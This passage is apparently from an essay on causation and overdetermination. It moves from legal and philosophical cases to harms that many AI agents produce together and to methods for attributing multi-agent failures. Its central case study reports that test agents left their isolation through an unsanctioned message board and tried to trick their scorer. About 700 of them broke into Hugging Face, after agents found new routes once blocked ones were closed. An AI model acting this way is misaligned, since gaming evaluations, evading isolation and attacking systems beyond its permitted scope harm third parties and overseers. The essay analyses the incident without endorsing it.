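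The decision concerns what particular contracts cover, so its reach is limited. The UK Supreme Court reasoned that the parties could not reasonably have intended uninsured cases of disease elsewhere to defeat a claim. But courts have since applied its approach to other policy wordings. Mishcon de Reya's *Court of Appeal delivers good news for "at the premises" policy holders* (2024) describes a later ruling that again favoured policyholders, on insurance against disease at the premises themselves.

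### Cause, liability and the division of damages

After finding that an act was a cause, a court must still decide whether anyone is liable and how much they must pay. *Unnecessary and Insufficient Factual Causes* (2023) argues that the law has a single concept of factual cause, which includes causes that were neither necessary nor sufficient. The paper treats the scope of a legal rule and the calculation of losses as later stages that depend on the context.

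People can cause harm without being liable for it. For example, one of the twenty might have reasonably believed that she was helping to move a broken-down bus to safety. The Restatement also excuses people whose contribution to a sufficient set was trivial. It still counts them as causes but limits the scope of their liability. Conversely, the insurers in the COVID-19 case did nothing to cause the closures but had to pay for them because they had promised to.

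The but-for test can return when courts calculate losses, because damages usually aim to put the claimant in the position she would have been in without the wrong. If two railways wrongfully burn a farm, the farm would be intact without their wrongs, but if one railway's fire merges with a fire that lightning started, the farm would have burnt even without any wrong. This is the best argument for the *Cook* rule, and it is consistent with the railway's fire being a cause. The Minnesota judges still held the railway liable.

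The COVID-19 insurers made a similar argument at this stage. They relied on a case about a New Orleans hotel damaged by a hurricane. The hotel's insurer had successfully argued that the hotel would have lost the same business even if it had been undamaged, because the hurricane had devastated the city around it. George Leggatt was one of the arbitrators who accepted this argument, and Mr Justice Hamblen upheld their decision on appeal. By 2021 both men were on the Supreme Court, and they wrote the main judgment in the COVID-19 case, which overruled the hotel decision.

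When several people are jointly and severally liable, the claimant can recover her whole loss from any one of them, though she cannot recover it more than once. Suppose the bus was worth £200,000, all twenty pushers are liable, and the owner can find only one of them with any money. She can recover the full £200,000 from him. He can then ask the other nineteen to contribute, but he bears the risk that they cannot pay. If each were liable only for an equal share, she would receive £10,000 from him and would probably never recover the rest.

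The owner's claim therefore doesn't depend on causal shares. A court could not use degrees of responsibility to divide the loss anyway, because they do not add up to 1. If each pusher paid 1/7 of the loss, the owner would receive about £571,000. Shares do matter when the person who paid seeks contributions from the others, but a court can divide the loss equally or by how badly each behaved.

The American Law Institute separates the same questions. Sebok, in *Damages*, explains that section 27 leaves apportionment for later, and that section 12 of the Restatement's part on remedies takes it up. When two wrongful acts simultaneously cause a harm, both wrongdoers are liable for all or part of the damages. (Many American states have restricted joint and several liability, so what a claimant can recover from one defendant varies.)

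### Parfit on acts that together harm

Moral philosophers face a similar problem without contracts or statutes to settle it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment and that either shot alone would have killed him. If harming someone means making him worse off than he would otherwise have been, neither X nor Y harms Parfit. So it seems that neither acts wrongly, at least if their acts are judged by their effects.

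Parfit rejects the inference. He thinks it rests on the mistaken assumption that if an act is wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act can matter. He argues that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Parfit would have lived if both X and Y had acted differently, so together they make him worse off, and each acts wrongly.

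Schaffer cites people's responsibility for overdetermined outcomes as evidence that each act is a cause. Parfit can condemn both shooters without deciding whether each shot was a cause, because his argument concerns what the shooters do together.

Parfit holds that the group that does the harm is the *smallest* group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. It has to be the smallest because Parfit would also have lived if X, Y and a pianist in another country had all acted differently, but the pianist did nothing wrong. The minimality clause in the Halpern–Pearl definitions excludes the pianist in the same way, and in simple cases the smallest group is a joint cause under the modified definition.

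His answer works for two shooters but needs adjusting for the bus, where 77,520 groups of seven are tied for smallest. The natural adjustment is to count a person's act if it belongs to at least one of these groups. Even then, the principle has the same problem as the modified definition with the obedient gang, whose follower fires only because the leader does. The smallest group that could have saved the victim is the leader alone, so the principle does not explain why the follower acted wrongly. It also does not explain why X acts wrongly if lightning strikes Parfit at the moment X shoots him, because lightning is not an act and X's shot therefore belongs to no set of harmful acts.

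It is also unclear why belonging to a group should make each member's act wrong. The woman who thought she was saving the bus belongs to the same groups as those who wanted to wreck it. Parfit's later principles give part of an answer, because they take account of what people know. He imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an imperceptible amount. This case differs from the shooting, since each press does add to the total pain. Parfit holds that each torturer acts wrongly if he knows that together they cause severe pain and believes that enough of the others will press their buttons too. By this test, those who knew what they were doing at the bus acted wrongly, but the woman is excused.

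Ben Eggleston argues in *Does Participation Matter?* (2003) that Parfit is inconsistent. In discussing rescues, Parfit holds that I should not join a group that will save its people without me if I could save others elsewhere. Taking part in the group's rescue then seems to count for nothing, which makes it puzzling that taking part in a killing counts for so much. Björn Petersson replied in 2004 that each act in the shooting belongs to the relevant set because of how it is causally related to the death, and that Parfit's point was never about the value of mere participation.

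Petersson's reply is good, and it can be extended to the follower and the lightning. The follower's bullet and X's bullet were each enough to kill the victim, regardless of who or what else was killing the victim. But the reply makes the argument depend on a view of individual causation that Parfit seemed not to need.

If X is certain that Y will shoot, holding his fire will save nobody, so someone who cares only about outcomes may see no reason for him to refrain. Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) provides the basis for an answer. Suppose that X and Y both follow the rule "refrain only if refraining would make a difference". If both shoot, neither has broken the rule, because the other's shot would have killed the victim anyway. The victim can therefore die even when everyone obeys this rule, but not when everyone obeys a rule against joining in a killing. This is a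 strong reason to prefer the second rule when both people are still deciding, but a weaker one when Y will shoot whatever X does. X cannot then improve the outcome, so his reason to refrain must come from what he would be doing to the victim.

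## Harms that many AI agents produce redundantly

People rarely overdetermine a harm by accident, but AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by running programs, sending messages or placing orders) can do so much more easily. A company can run thousands of copies of one model on similar tasks at once, and whatever leads one copy to do something harmful is likely to lead others to do it too. Stopping just one copy may then not prevent the harm.

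*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on what the agents are trying to achieve and whether they cooperate. To work out what caused a harm, we need to know how the harm depends on which agents act. That dependence can be the same whether the agents collude or have never interacted.

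### Four ways a harm can depend on the agents

Suppose three agents work on a company's website, and each independently publishes the same password on a public page. One publication is enough to expose it, so the equation is E = max(A1, A2, A3), as for the firing squad. Under the modified definition, the three publications together are the only cause of the exposure.

Other harms occur only when enough agents act. Suppose that 100 agents trade shares in a fund, that the price collapses if at least 40 of them sell within an hour, and that 60 sell. If each agent decides independently, the joint causes are all the groups of 60 − 40 + 1 = 21 sellers.

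Trading agents rarely sell equal amounts, though. Suppose one agent sells 30 lots, fifty others sell one lot each, and the price collapses if sales reach 40 lots. Total sales are 80 lots, so preventing the collapse means withholding at least 41. The large seller and any 11 of the small ones are a joint cause, and so are any 41 small sellers.

In a third kind of case, replacements stand idle. A company's software sends a false invoice to one agent for payment, and passes it to a second agent if the first refuses, and then to a third. Let Wi be 1 if agent i is willing to pay and Pi be 1 if it does pay:

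P1 = W1

P2 = 1 if W2 = 1 and P1 = 0, and P2 = 0 otherwise

P3 = 1 if W3 = 1 and P1 = P2 = 0, and P3 = 0 otherwise

The company loses the money if any of the three agents pays. All three are willing, so the first pays and the others do nothing. If the first had refused, the second would have paid, and the company would still have lost the money. But if we hold P2 and P3, which represent whether the second and third agents pay, fixed at their actual value of 0, the loss depends on the first agent, so its payment is a cause by itself. The idle agents are not parts of any cause.

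People who say "if we don't build it, someone else will" are describing idle replacements. If they are right, holding back would not prevent the harm, but what they build can still be a cause of it. Under the modified definition, it is a full cause as long as the replacement has not yet acted.

Finally, some harms occur only if every system does the same thing. An applicant sends her CV to five employers, each of which uses an AI model to decide whom to interview. She gets no interview only if all five reject her, so N = min(R1, R2, R3, R4, R5). Each rejection is then a but-for cause, because after the other four rejections, whether she gets an interview depends on the fifth. An employer would therefore be wrong to think that its own rejection hardly mattered because four others had rejected her too.

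| How the harm depends on the agents | Example | But-for causes | Causes under the modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One act is enough | Three agents publish a password | None | All three publications together |
| More act than the threshold requires | 60 agents sell and 40 sales are enough | None | Any 21 sales together |
| Replacements stand idle | One agent pays while two wait | None | The payment by itself |
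| The harm needs every act | Five models reject an applicant | All five rejections | Each rejection by itself |

### Many users of one model

Unrelated systems can produce all of these harms, but sharing a model changes how often they happen. Suppose that each employer's model wrongly rejects one in ten qualified applicants. If the five models make their mistakes independently, all five reject a given qualified applicant with probability (1/10)⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five employers use the same model and it always gives the same answer for the same applicant, the probability is 1 in 10, ten thousand times higher. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) measures this effect by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the failures were independent.

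Sharing has the opposite effect when one act is enough. Suppose that five agents each have a one in ten chance of publishing a password. If they err independently, at least one publishes it with probability

1 − (9/10)⁵ ≈ 0.41,

and in about 80 per cent of those cases exactly one does, so the exposure has an ordinary but-for cause. If the five are copies that always behave alike, the probability of exposure falls to 0.1, but when it happens, all five have published the password. Using copies makes this harm rarer and also guarantees that it is overdetermined when it occurs. (Real copies behave less uniformly than this, because they work in different situations and their output is partly random.)

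Using the same model can be sensible for each user but bad for the group. Kleinberg and Raghavan show in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that employers can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is the most accurate option for any single employer.

When the harmful agents are copies, their developer may also be a cause. Suppose a developer deploys five copies that would not otherwise have existed, and all five publish the password. The developer is like the officer who orders the execution but does not shoot. Its decision to deploy the copies is a cause by itself, and the five publications are a joint cause. The decision's degree of responsibility is 1 however many copies there are, while each copy's is 1/5. In the case of the job applicant, a shared model is an additional cause, but each employer is still a cause by itself, because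 she would have had an interview if any one of them had overruled the model.

The developer might reply that the employers would otherwise have bought a rival's model, which would have rejected her too. But the rival's model is then only an unused backup. We can hold fixed the fact that it did not reject her, so the developer's decision to sell its own model is still a cause by itself.

Some systems also have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among others. If the orchestrator publishes the password itself and two subordinates publish whatever it publishes, the subordinates don't count as causes, like the followers in the obedient gang, unless the causal model has a separate variable for an instruction that led all three to publish. With people, it can be hard to tell whether a follower responded to an order or an example. Agents usually leave a log of their messages and actions,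 which gives us better evidence about which causal model is right.

### Seven hundred agents and one intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant them to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

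If we treat the 700 as interchangeable and independent, the threshold formula gives the causes of the intrusion for any number of agents that it might have needed:

| Agents needed | Acts in each cause | Number of causes | Degree of responsibility of each agent's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 1 | 1/700 |
| 50 | 651 | A 76-digit number | 1/651 |
| 700 | 1 | 700 | 1 |

If it took fifty agents, for example, any 651 could have prevented the intrusion by holding back, since only 49 would have been left.

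Whether the intrusion needed one agent or fifty matters a lot to anyone planning a defence, but it hardly changes each agent's degree of responsibility. That responsibility reaches 1/10 only if the intrusion needed at least 691 of the 700 agents.

The figure of 700 is an estimate. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly meant to help the attack. They warn that such models make mistakes in this kind of analysis. About 5 per cent of the agents involved also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the search counted fifty agents too many, the joint causes in the first two rows would each have fifty fewer members, but each act in the last row would still be a cause by itself.

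Nobody knows the threshold, because the logs of the actual attack do not show what would have happened if fewer agents had taken part. Running the test again with different numbers of agents could help find it, but OpenAI has restricted access to the research model that about 95 per cent of the agents used, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it.

The investigators find it hard to judge how much the coordination helped the agents, if at all, but they think the agents on the board achieved some things that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have achieved alone. Some of the agents' experiments needed one agent to risk failing its own task so that others could learn from the result. This is evidence that those projects, which aimed to trick the scorer, needed more than one agent. We cannot infer from it how many agents the intrusion into Hugging Face needed.

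### Whether the agents were interchangeable

Unlike the marksmen in a firing squad, who are symmetric because they all do the same thing at the same time, the agents did different things at different times, and a few of them made the discoveries the others relied on. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose data. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it on the board. Within hours, hundreds of agents were using it, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary. A third agent gained deeper access that afternoon and became one of the attack's main coordinators.

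According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a single agent was responsible for the principal chain of steps that compromised Hugging Face. The figure of 700 is therefore not the number of agents that caused the initial break-in. Only about a fifth of the agents active on the board were taking part in the attack before the first discovery, and over 90 per cent were afterwards. Agents that joined later could not have caused a disclosure that had already happened.

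If this agent had not found the way into Hugging Face, another copy might well have found it a little later. OpenAI describes two agents that independently got past the same barrier in its own test environment within a day. Agents also founded two message boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the more popular one did not know about the other. If another copy would have found the same way in, the first agent's discovery was not a but-for cause of the intrusion, but it was a cause by itself, because no other copy had made it yet.

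OpenAI's account of a later step fits this pattern closely. One agent confirmed that the step would work but did not take it, and another agent took it soon afterwards. The first agent was at most an unused backup for the second, whereas two marksmen who both fire play the same causal role.

There is more redundancy among the hundreds who came later, since many of them could use or reproduce what the first few had found. They did not all do the same job, however. Wijk and colleagues describe agents specialising in separate "lanes", with coordinators assigning others to them. To see how this affects the verdict, suppose, with invented numbers, that an intrusion needs three jobs and that one agent works on job A, four on job B and 200 on job C. Any agent assigned to a job can complete it. The intrusion I then depends on the agents as follows:

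I = min(A1, max(B1, …, B4), max(C1, …, C200)).

Stopping everyone on any one job would prevent the intrusion. The single agent on job A is therefore a cause by itself, the four on job B are a joint cause, and so are the 200 on job C. Each agent's degree of responsibility is 1 on job A, 1/4 on job B and 1/200 on job C. If we had counted 205 participants and applied a threshold rule, we would have missed these differences.

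Most of the agents were more like people who hear about an opportunity and take it than like soldiers under orders, though they would not have heard about it without the board. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classed 97 of them as interested in the scorer and found that only 25 gave an assignment or the division of labour as a reason. The roles were therefore less like a chain of command than the phrase "sprawling hierarchy" suggests in Axios's *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), although one agent did send hundreds of assignments for other projects on the board.

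Two other events look like natural experiments on whether particular agents were needed. In the first, one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part, and the attack went ahead. This shows that the attack could succeed without that agent, but not that it could have succeeded without any of the agents that took part. The second event is more informative. By early on 12 July, all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues' analysis ranked as the most important coordinators had stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Activity fell sharply, but OpenAI reports that agents still got into Hugging Face's source code on 13 July. That step did not require the coordinators to be running, but it used a key that agents had obtained from Hugging Face's systems, and earlier work may have made that key available.

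Whether the intrusion was redundant also depends on how we define the outcome. OpenAI counts 41 Hugging Face servers on which agents ran their own commands, and four private code repositories that they downloaded. If the outcome is that agents ran commands on at least one server, many of the 700 agents made no difference. If the outcome is that they ran commands on as many as 41 servers, an agent that reached a server no other agent would have reached is a but-for cause.

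### What OpenAI contributed

All the agents came from one source. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to one research model, which the company had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and was testing with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had paused some tests in early July after agents compromised one of its internal systems, and it approved resuming them on 7 July. Without that approval, these agents would not have been running, so the approval was an individual cause of the intrusion, whether the 700 agents were individual or joint causes.

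OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents. If the intrusion needed all three, each was a but-for cause. There is good evidence that the impossible tasks mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Removing them would probably have prevented most of the activity, but the intrusion might still have happened if a handful of the remaining agents were enough to cause it.

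Whether the missing safeguards were a but-for cause depends on how many agents the intrusion needed. OpenAI built a new test after the incident and found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that its public products use. We can crudely assume that these safeguards would have cut the number of attackers from 700 to 7. If the intrusion needed fifty agents, seven could not have managed it, and the absence of the safeguards was a but-for cause. If it needed only one, the absence was not a but-for cause but part of a joint cause with eight members, along with the acts of the seven agents that would have attacked anyway. This calculation ignores the agents' influence on one another. If far fewer of them had been looking for ways to cheat, the message board might never have attracted enough agents to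 support an attack.

OpenAI now recommends several independent layers of security, so that attackers have to get past all of them. If any one of three layers would have stopped an attack by working, each layer's failure is a but-for cause of the attack's success, just like each rejection in the case of the job applicant. The people in charge of one layer therefore cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that the other two also failed.

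Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. If acting on any one warning would have prevented the intrusion, each failure to act was a but-for cause, but it is uncertain whether acting on one would have been enough. When OpenAI did respond in early July, it blocked the routes that agents had been using, and within days agents had found another. A failure to act therefore counts as a but-for cause only if the missing response would have been stronger than that one, such as keeping the tests switched off.

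### Agents that react to one another

The threshold formula assumes that each agent would have acted whatever the others did. Trading agents often violate this assumption, since one agent's sale lowers the price and the lower price leads another to sell. Take the 60 sellers again, with a collapse if 40 sell, but suppose that they sell in a chain. The first sells because of some news, the second sells because the first did, and so on to the sixtieth:

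A2 = A1, A3 = A2, …, A60 = A59.

If the fortieth agent had not sold, none of the later agents would have sold either, leaving 39 sales and no collapse. The same reasoning applies to every earlier agent, so each of the first forty sales is a but-for cause. If the forty-first agent had not sold, the price would still have collapsed after the first forty sales. Under the modified definition, the last twenty sales are not parts of causes, because stopping all twenty would not have prevented the collapse, and a group that includes any earlier sale is not minimal.

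| How the 60 agents decide | First 40 sales | Last 20 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | Parts of joint causes with 21 members | Parts of joint causes with 21 members |
| In a chain | Each a cause by itself | Not part of any cause |

The same agents sell the same shares in both cases. The verdict for the chain seems right if the collapse happened before the forty-first agent sold. It is less convincing if the fund adds up the sales at the end of the hour and all sixty count equally. Under the updated definition, all sixty sales are causes in both cases.

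Real agents often react to one another. Agent 1 sells because agent 2 is selling, and agent 2 keeps selling because agent 1 is. If we write this as A1 = A2 and A2 = A1, the equations form a loop and have two solutions instead of one, since they hold whether both agents sell or neither does. The usual remedy is to give each agent a separate variable for every minute, so that what it does at 10:02 depends on what others did at 10:01. This restores a definite answer about each sale, but it turns sixty agents into thousands of candidate causes, and we still have to decide how to combine the verdicts on an agent's many acts.

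Analyzing the Hugging Face agents would require a model of this kind, because they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. An agent could learn from the board, change its plans and post something that changed other agents' plans. The calculation with joint causes of 700 or 651 members treats the 700 agents as if each had made one decision without communicating with the others.

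### Harms with no sharp threshold

Some harms build up so slowly that nobody can say when they occurred. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems take over more of what humans do. This could happen without any system seizing power. Companies and governments now have reasons to serve human interests because they depend on workers, customers and citizens, and those reasons could weaken as they come to depend on people less.

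Suppose, as a simple model, that a society has 1,000 equally important institutions, that 900 of them hand their decisions to AI systems, and that people have lost control of the society if at least 600 do so. Each joint cause of the loss then has 900 − 600 + 1 = 301 members. But 600 is arbitrary. If the true threshold is somewhere between 500 and 700, each joint cause has between 201 and 401 members. As with the number of people needed to push the bus, the vagueness affects how large the joint causes are but not which institutions belong to them.

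The institutions would not decide independently, either. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that competition pressures companies to replace people when their rivals do. If a company that kept its human staff would have lost its customers to an automated rival, the rival is an idle replacement. The company that does automate is then a full cause of people's loss of influence over that business, even if holding out would have achieved nothing. Unlike one company's restraint, a law that bound every competitor would have made a difference.

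We could also avoid choosing a threshold by treating influence as an amount. Suppose people's influence starts at 100 per cent and falls by 0.1 percentage points each time one of 1,000 institutions hands over its decisions, so that 900 handovers leave it at 10 per cent. If the outcome is that influence is exactly 10 per cent, each of the 900 handovers is a but-for cause. But so is each of the 100 decisions to keep people in charge, since influence would have been 9.9 per cent if one more institution had handed over its decisions. The votes against a motion raise the same problem if the outcome is that it passes exactly 9–2.

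A better description of the outcome is that influence fell to 10 per cent *or lower*. That outcome requires at least 900 handovers, and exactly 900 happened, so each of them is a but-for cause. The 100 institutions that resisted are not causes, because influence would still have been 10 per cent or lower if one of them had given way. The same method works for any harm that gets worse with each contribution, because every contribution was needed for the harm to be at least as bad as it was.

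But if we ask why people's influence fell below a half, which takes 501 handovers, no single institution was needed, and each joint cause has 400 members. That question is better if something important changes at a half, for instance if people can no longer outvote the AI systems. If nothing does, there is little reason to treat 399 of the 900 handovers as surplus, because each reduced people's influence by the same amount.

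## Methods for attributing a harm among AI agents

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, its developer wants to know which agent to fix. Most research on this question looks for one agent and one mistake, which works badly when several agents made the same mistake and fewer would have been enough to cause the failure. Searching for sets of agents works better, but it usually requires rerunning the system many times, and it does not settle who should pay for a harm.

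### One decisive error

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues define a decisive error for systems in which language-model agents take turns. An agent's mistake in a failed run is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps free to adjust. The paper holds the agent that made the earliest decisive error responsible for the failure.

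This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties. If one agent downloads the wrong table and a second fails to check it, both mistakes may be decisive, but the definition selects only the first agent. The definition is also unclear about the later steps, which Zhang and colleagues adjust "to ensure correctness". If that meant correcting every later mistake, the first mistake in any run would be decisive. It makes more sense to let later agents respond to the correction but to leave in place any mistakes that don't depend on it.

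Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems that were trying to answer questions of the kind people give to AI assistants. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a particular question. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the logs came from these systems and the other 58 from a single hand-built one. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs and naming one agent and one step for each failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and discussed these until they agreed. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to choose the most serious one. Nobody reran the systems to test what a correction would have achieved, so the labels record the experts' judgments about this.

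Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. A model could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly narrow the log to the half it judged to contain the mistake. Averaged over four test settings with GPT-4o, the best method for finding agents was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best method for finding steps was right 14.2 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have scored about 21 and 12 per cent, so the models were useful for finding agents but barely better than chance at finding steps.

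Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, ran the same three methods with a newer open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B. The best scores were 51.1 per cent for finding the agent and 33.7 per cent for finding the step. This was an improvement for steps but not for agents, although the figures are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones because Du and Chen pooled all 184 logs.

Other work from 2026 gives the model more help but still attributes each failure to one agent and one step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a model judge whether repairing each suspicious step would have prevented the failure and returns the earliest decisive step and its agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a newer benchmark, also scores one agent and one step per failure.

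A much larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, replaces expert judgment with an experiment. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the benchmark's makers took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept only those that then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with known causes. These labels are better founded than the experts' labels, because the same run is known to have succeeded without the error. But every failure in the benchmark has a but-for cause, because the procedure discards runs in which redundancy prevents the failure. For example, if three agents vote correctly and someone inserts an error into one of them, the majority is still right and the run is discarded.

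### Three agents that vote

Suppose three agents independently answer a yes-or-no question and the system adopts the majority's answer. The correct answer is yes, but all three say no. Let Ei be 1 if agent i errs and F be 1 if the system fails:

F = 1 if E1 + E2 + E3 ≥ 2, and F = 0 otherwise.

If three agents decide by majority vote and all three err, correcting any one of them doesn't change the outcome, because the other two still outvote it. No single error is decisive, so the rule that picks the earliest decisive error identifies no agent. If only two agents had erred, both errors would have been decisive, because correcting either one would have changed the outcome.

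This is a threshold rule with n = 3 and t = 2, so under the modified definition each joint cause has 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 members. The three joint causes are agents 1 and 2, agents 1 and 3, and agents 2 and 3. Each agent is part of two joint causes and has degree of responsibility 1/2. This result is also more useful to the developer, who has to fix two agents before the system gets the question right.

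*DCFA* (2026) allows for failures that no single correction can repair, and in those cases it defines the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. This helps when some errors matter more than others, but here all three corrections achieve equally little, and the method still requires choosing one error as decisive.

Some methods can return several agents. *POIROT* (2026) marks every component as faulty or not and counts an answer as correct only if the whole list is right. *VerifyMAS* (2026) tells its model to name each agent that contributed, and to leave out agents that only followed a faulty one unless their own action also contributed. For the vote, both methods could correctly list all three agents, but the list wouldn't show whether the developer must fix one, two or all of them. In the obedient gang, the follower's bullet was lethal too, so *VerifyMAS* still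 leaves its model to decide whether the follower's own action contributed.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark of 289 failures for which experts can give different plausible answers. *DeFA* (2026) likewise notes that some failures in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer. Accepting more than one answer is fairer to a method that names agent 2 when an expert named agent 1, but it does not represent a joint cause. A scorer that accepts either agent treats changing one of them as a sufficient repair, whereas a joint cause requires changing both.

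It is hard to know how often real failures are redundant. Du and Chen built a system in which three agents solve school mathematics problems in parallel and a fourth, the aggregator, combines their answers. Of 145 failures, 138 involved both a solver and the aggregator. (They report a range of 95 to 98 per cent across three sets of cases, but one set had 43 of 47, or 91 per cent.) They call these failures joint, but also describe the aggregator as a but-for cause, because it had a duty to combine the answers properly and could have prevented the failure. Most of these cases therefore resemble the lock with two keys more than the three voters, and a search for a single culprit would identify one responsible agent but miss another.

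A harm may also occur without any agent making a mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "diffuse causation" for harms that emerge from many individually reasonable actions, and concludes that only the participating agents together can be held to have caused them. The formal definitions can be more specific, because they require only that each agent had an alternative action, whether or not the action it took was a mistake. For example, the joint causes in the trading agents case are the same even if every sale was sensible.

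### Why the search grows so quickly

To find the causes of a failure among 20 agents by testing one agent at a time, a developer needs 20 reruns. Testing every pair takes another 190, and testing every group of any size takes

2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575

in total. At one minute per rerun, that is about two years. Each additional agent doubles the time. The modified definition also lets us freeze variables, so each variable can be changed, frozen or left alone, which gives about 3.5 billion combinations for 20 variables.

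Two shortcuts reduce the number of reruns. Once a pair is found to be a cause, minimality rules out every larger group that contains it. If the agents are interchangeable, only the size of the group matters, so 20 reruns are enough. The three-agent vote needs only two reruns, one with a single agent corrected and one with two. Neither shortcut helps much when agents have different jobs and influence one another.

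### Methods that handle groups

Meir Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) assigns blame to a group first, then uses the Shapley value to divide it among the members. A group's blameworthiness is the amount by which it could have lowered the probability of the harm, reduced if acting differently, including coordinating, would have been burdensome. The probabilities come from a distribution over causal models that represents what someone believed.

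If we are certain that all three voters will err and that correcting them costs nothing, one agent alone could not have lowered the probability of failure, while two or three together could have lowered it from 1 to 0. Each agent's share is therefore 1/3. The calculation needs a value for every group, and the number of groups doubles with each added agent, as it does in the search for causes. The paper offers a definition rather than a practical tool, and the beliefs and costs it requires must come from elsewhere.

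In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic compare ways of dividing blame for a team's poor performance among agents that make a series of decisions under uncertainty. The methods use a model of the environment and the agents' policies, the rules by which they choose actions. The paper shows that Shapley shares do not always give an agent a reason to perform better, and that a related measure, the Banzhaf index, can assign too much blame in total.

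The vote illustrates the second problem. An agent's Banzhaf index is the fraction of possible groups of the other agents that could prevent the failure only if that agent joined. Agent 1 could join nobody, agent 2, agent 3, or both. Joining would enable the group to prevent the failure in two of these four cases, so agent 1's index is 1/2. The three agents' indices add up to 3/2, although there was only one failure to assign blame for. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a measure that avoids both problems but leaves some of the blame unassigned.

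Their *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) examines responsibility for one particular outcome rather than general performance. It translates the decision process into a structural model, which can be used to work out how the run that occurred would have gone if certain agents had acted differently at certain steps. Existing definitions can identify odd causes when one agent's action depends on another's, so the paper proposes a definition that tracks this dependence. It also argues that an agent's responsibility should reflect how many causes it takes part in and whether it could manipulate its own score. In simulations, the choice of definition changed the responsibility agents received. The method requires a full model of how the environment responds, which a developer has for a game but rarely for agents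 that browse the web.

*Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System* (Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025) uses a simpler formalism, which describes the world as a series of states, with events that lead from one state to the next. Two events overdetermine an outcome if it occurred, would still have occurred if only one of them had been missing, and would not have occurred if both had been. The paper's example is an electric chair with two switches in parallel, designed as a modern firing squad.

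Checking one pair of events takes time proportional to the length of the run, and checking all pairs multiplies this by roughly the square of the number of events. This is much faster than searching all groups. If we treat each wrong vote as an event that might not have happened, the test finds all three pairs of voters, but only because the joint causes there have two members. In a squad of ten, no pair passes the test, because eight other bullets remain. Sarmiento and colleagues suggest an extension, which they only sketch, that first removes other events until a pair passes. This brings back the search over groups.

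The paper's main contribution is a classification of overdetermination by timing and by route. If two switches, each able to electrocute the victim, close at once, the case is symmetric in the sense used for the marksmen. If one closes later, the classification depends on whether the model requires a victim to be alive to be electrocuted. If it does, the first switch preempts the second. If it doesn't, current flows through both and both contribute. The same question arises when two agents send a command to delete a file a second apart, and we can't answer it from a log of commands unless we know what the second command did.

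### Computing causes under the modified definition

Du and Chen's Audita applies the modified definition directly. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. The system first discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for minimal sets of the remaining messages, or of required interventions that nobody made, whose change would have prevented the harm. Finally, it reruns the system to check each set. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the number of changed and frozen variables in the smallest such test. For the three voters, nothing has to be frozen and each gets 1/2. (Chockler and Halpern don't count frozen variables, so the two measures can differ.)

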